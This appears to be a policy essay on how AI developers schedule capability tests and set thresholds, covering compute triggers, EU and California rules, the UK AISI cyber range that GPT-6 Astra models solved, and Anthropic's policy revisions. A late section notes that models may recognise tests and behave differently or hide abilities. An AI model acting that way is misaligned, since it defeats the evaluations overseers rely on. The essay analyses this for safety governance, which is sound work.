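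Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as crossed if AI could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, "effective compute", which combines them, grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

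### From compute triggers to judgement

Developers used to schedule tests by effective compute. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model needed a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, set the factor at two, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, at six. The time between tests follows from the rate of growth:

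months between tests = 12 × ln(trigger factor) ÷ ln(growth per year)

| Trigger | Growth of 9-fold a year | Growth of 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

In six months, effective compute would grow 3-fold at the slower rate and 9-fold at the faster one. A compute trigger, unlike a calendar schedule, therefore brings tests forward automatically when progress speeds up.

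Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule. Its policy now depends on whether the company determines that a new model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This determination can account for things that compute doesn't measure, such as better tools, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fourfold increase.

Anthropic had practical reasons to loosen the schedule. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months, and one round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company concluded that such a short interval favoured frequency over thoroughness. The FDA's default rule creates a similar problem for a device maker that retrains every quarter.

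### What the EU and California require

The law now backs these frameworks without setting their thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices match the two main sets of rules: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

The EU Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties for models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

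| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think it inadequate or is not following it | At least once a year; the developer must publish and justify a material change within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | To the EU's AI Office, by the time of release | To the public, by the time of release |
| Later reports | When something materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable; also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | When the developer releases a substantially modified version |

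Under the Code, if a developer changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier safety case, such as by training it further or giving it new tools, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is as safe as one already assessed. Between full assessments, signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose, based on factors such as elapsed time, compute or new tools.

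California's SB 53 lets developers decide what counts as "substantially modified", but they must explain in their frameworks how they decide. The AI Act gives vendors of hiring software a similar freedom. SB 53 also requires developers to submit a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover the period when staff are already using a model that has not been released to the public, which release-based rules miss.

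Under both sets of rules, a developer can violate the law by breaking its promise, but it can change the promise first. In California, it would have to publish its reasons.

### A hacking test that lasted one round

The clearest evidence that a model can outgrow its tier quickly comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with many standard defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it without human help.

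The run counts and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

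Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (0.78¹² is about 5%). Even that rate is very high for an attacker who can try again.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about the test conditions, which favoured the models in several ways. The institute tested the models with their safeguards disabled. The computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI was watching the network and responding. One Windows security feature was off, the systems lacked recent patches, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

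AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. The test therefore shows what the models could do in one unusual setting and does not measure their success rate against real companies.

OpenAI had changed its classification before AISI published. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI described tests of Astra from the previous few days and said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. That tier includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support the rating for both models.

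In this case the capability tier worked as intended, because the model's classification rose as soon as the developer had worrying evidence, months before the outside test.

The security company Irregular found a sharp increase in GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Irregular used different targets from AISI, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a developer deciding between High and Critical could have chosen the lower tier if it had relied on Irregular's test instead of AISI's.

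The higher tier also led to stronger safeguards. In an account of its preparations for release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would be weak protection against a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

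AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute now also has trouble measuring further progress, because a test that a model passes every time can show later improvement only in speed and cost.

### Two biology decisions

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the separate threshold for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap in ability.

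The second decision affects Anthropic's own safeguards less than one might expect. At the lower threshold, Anthropic already commits to filters, access controls, attempts to break its own defences, and security against theft. At the higher threshold, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could stop well-funded attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

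In May 2026, about six months before the November decision, Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely. The change may well have been an improvement, but it makes the November decision harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Developers that mark their own work

AI developers can change their own capability thresholds, whereas a medical device maker cannot redefine Class III when its product gets close to it. Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in July 2026. Under the new wording, a model would not meet the test for accelerating progress if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and argues that a steady overall pace is a reason to expect that pace to continue. This is a fair argument about one kind of risk, but the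 new wording also means that researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without a model crossing the threshold.

The February 2026 rewrite went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

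A unilateral pause might achieve little, but outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

Outside checks are limited too. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. A third party separately reviews each year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge its conclusions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's policy, approves of the policy's tighter security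 standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

Anthropic argues that fixed lists of tests and controls go out of date too quickly, and that third parties should ideally judge every developer's safety case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws on testing and auditing, and for evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Google DeepMind says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to the company.

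Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost when no law requires it to. But the policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it likes and, outside a few situations involving competitors, resume whenever it likes.

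### Abilities that tests miss

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. Testers may also fail to bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

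More capable models are also harder to test because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It responded by writing a report on the risk of sabotage, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Applying a higher tier's duties early is a sensible response to uncertain tests, and OpenAI did much the same when it could not rule out Critical.

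A released model can also cross its threshold with no change to its weights, because customers and attackers learn to use it better. AISI's remark about supporting software implies this. It is the capability equivalent of drift, and tests run only at release will not detect it. Anthropic's regular reports could, since they cover every public model, as long as the company repeats the tests with the newest tools instead of reusing old results.

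### Jumps between tests

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, which looks like a leap. Part of this may come from scoring only complete successes. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady improvement on each step produces a sudden jump in the final result. A developer would have some warning of the jump if it tracked the steps, but almost none if it counted only completed runs.

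Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer to deal with jumps in ability. Testers were supposed to find dangerous abilities while the model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold. If effective compute grew 9-fold a year, that would give nearly ten months' notice. In 2024, the company found that it could not predict abilities well enough to measure such a buffer with confidence, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide one. It now asks for a general case about risk, and it acknowledges in its August report that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

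The remaining gap is largest for models that a company uses only internally. Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, which could be well after the model gained the capabilities behind those risks.
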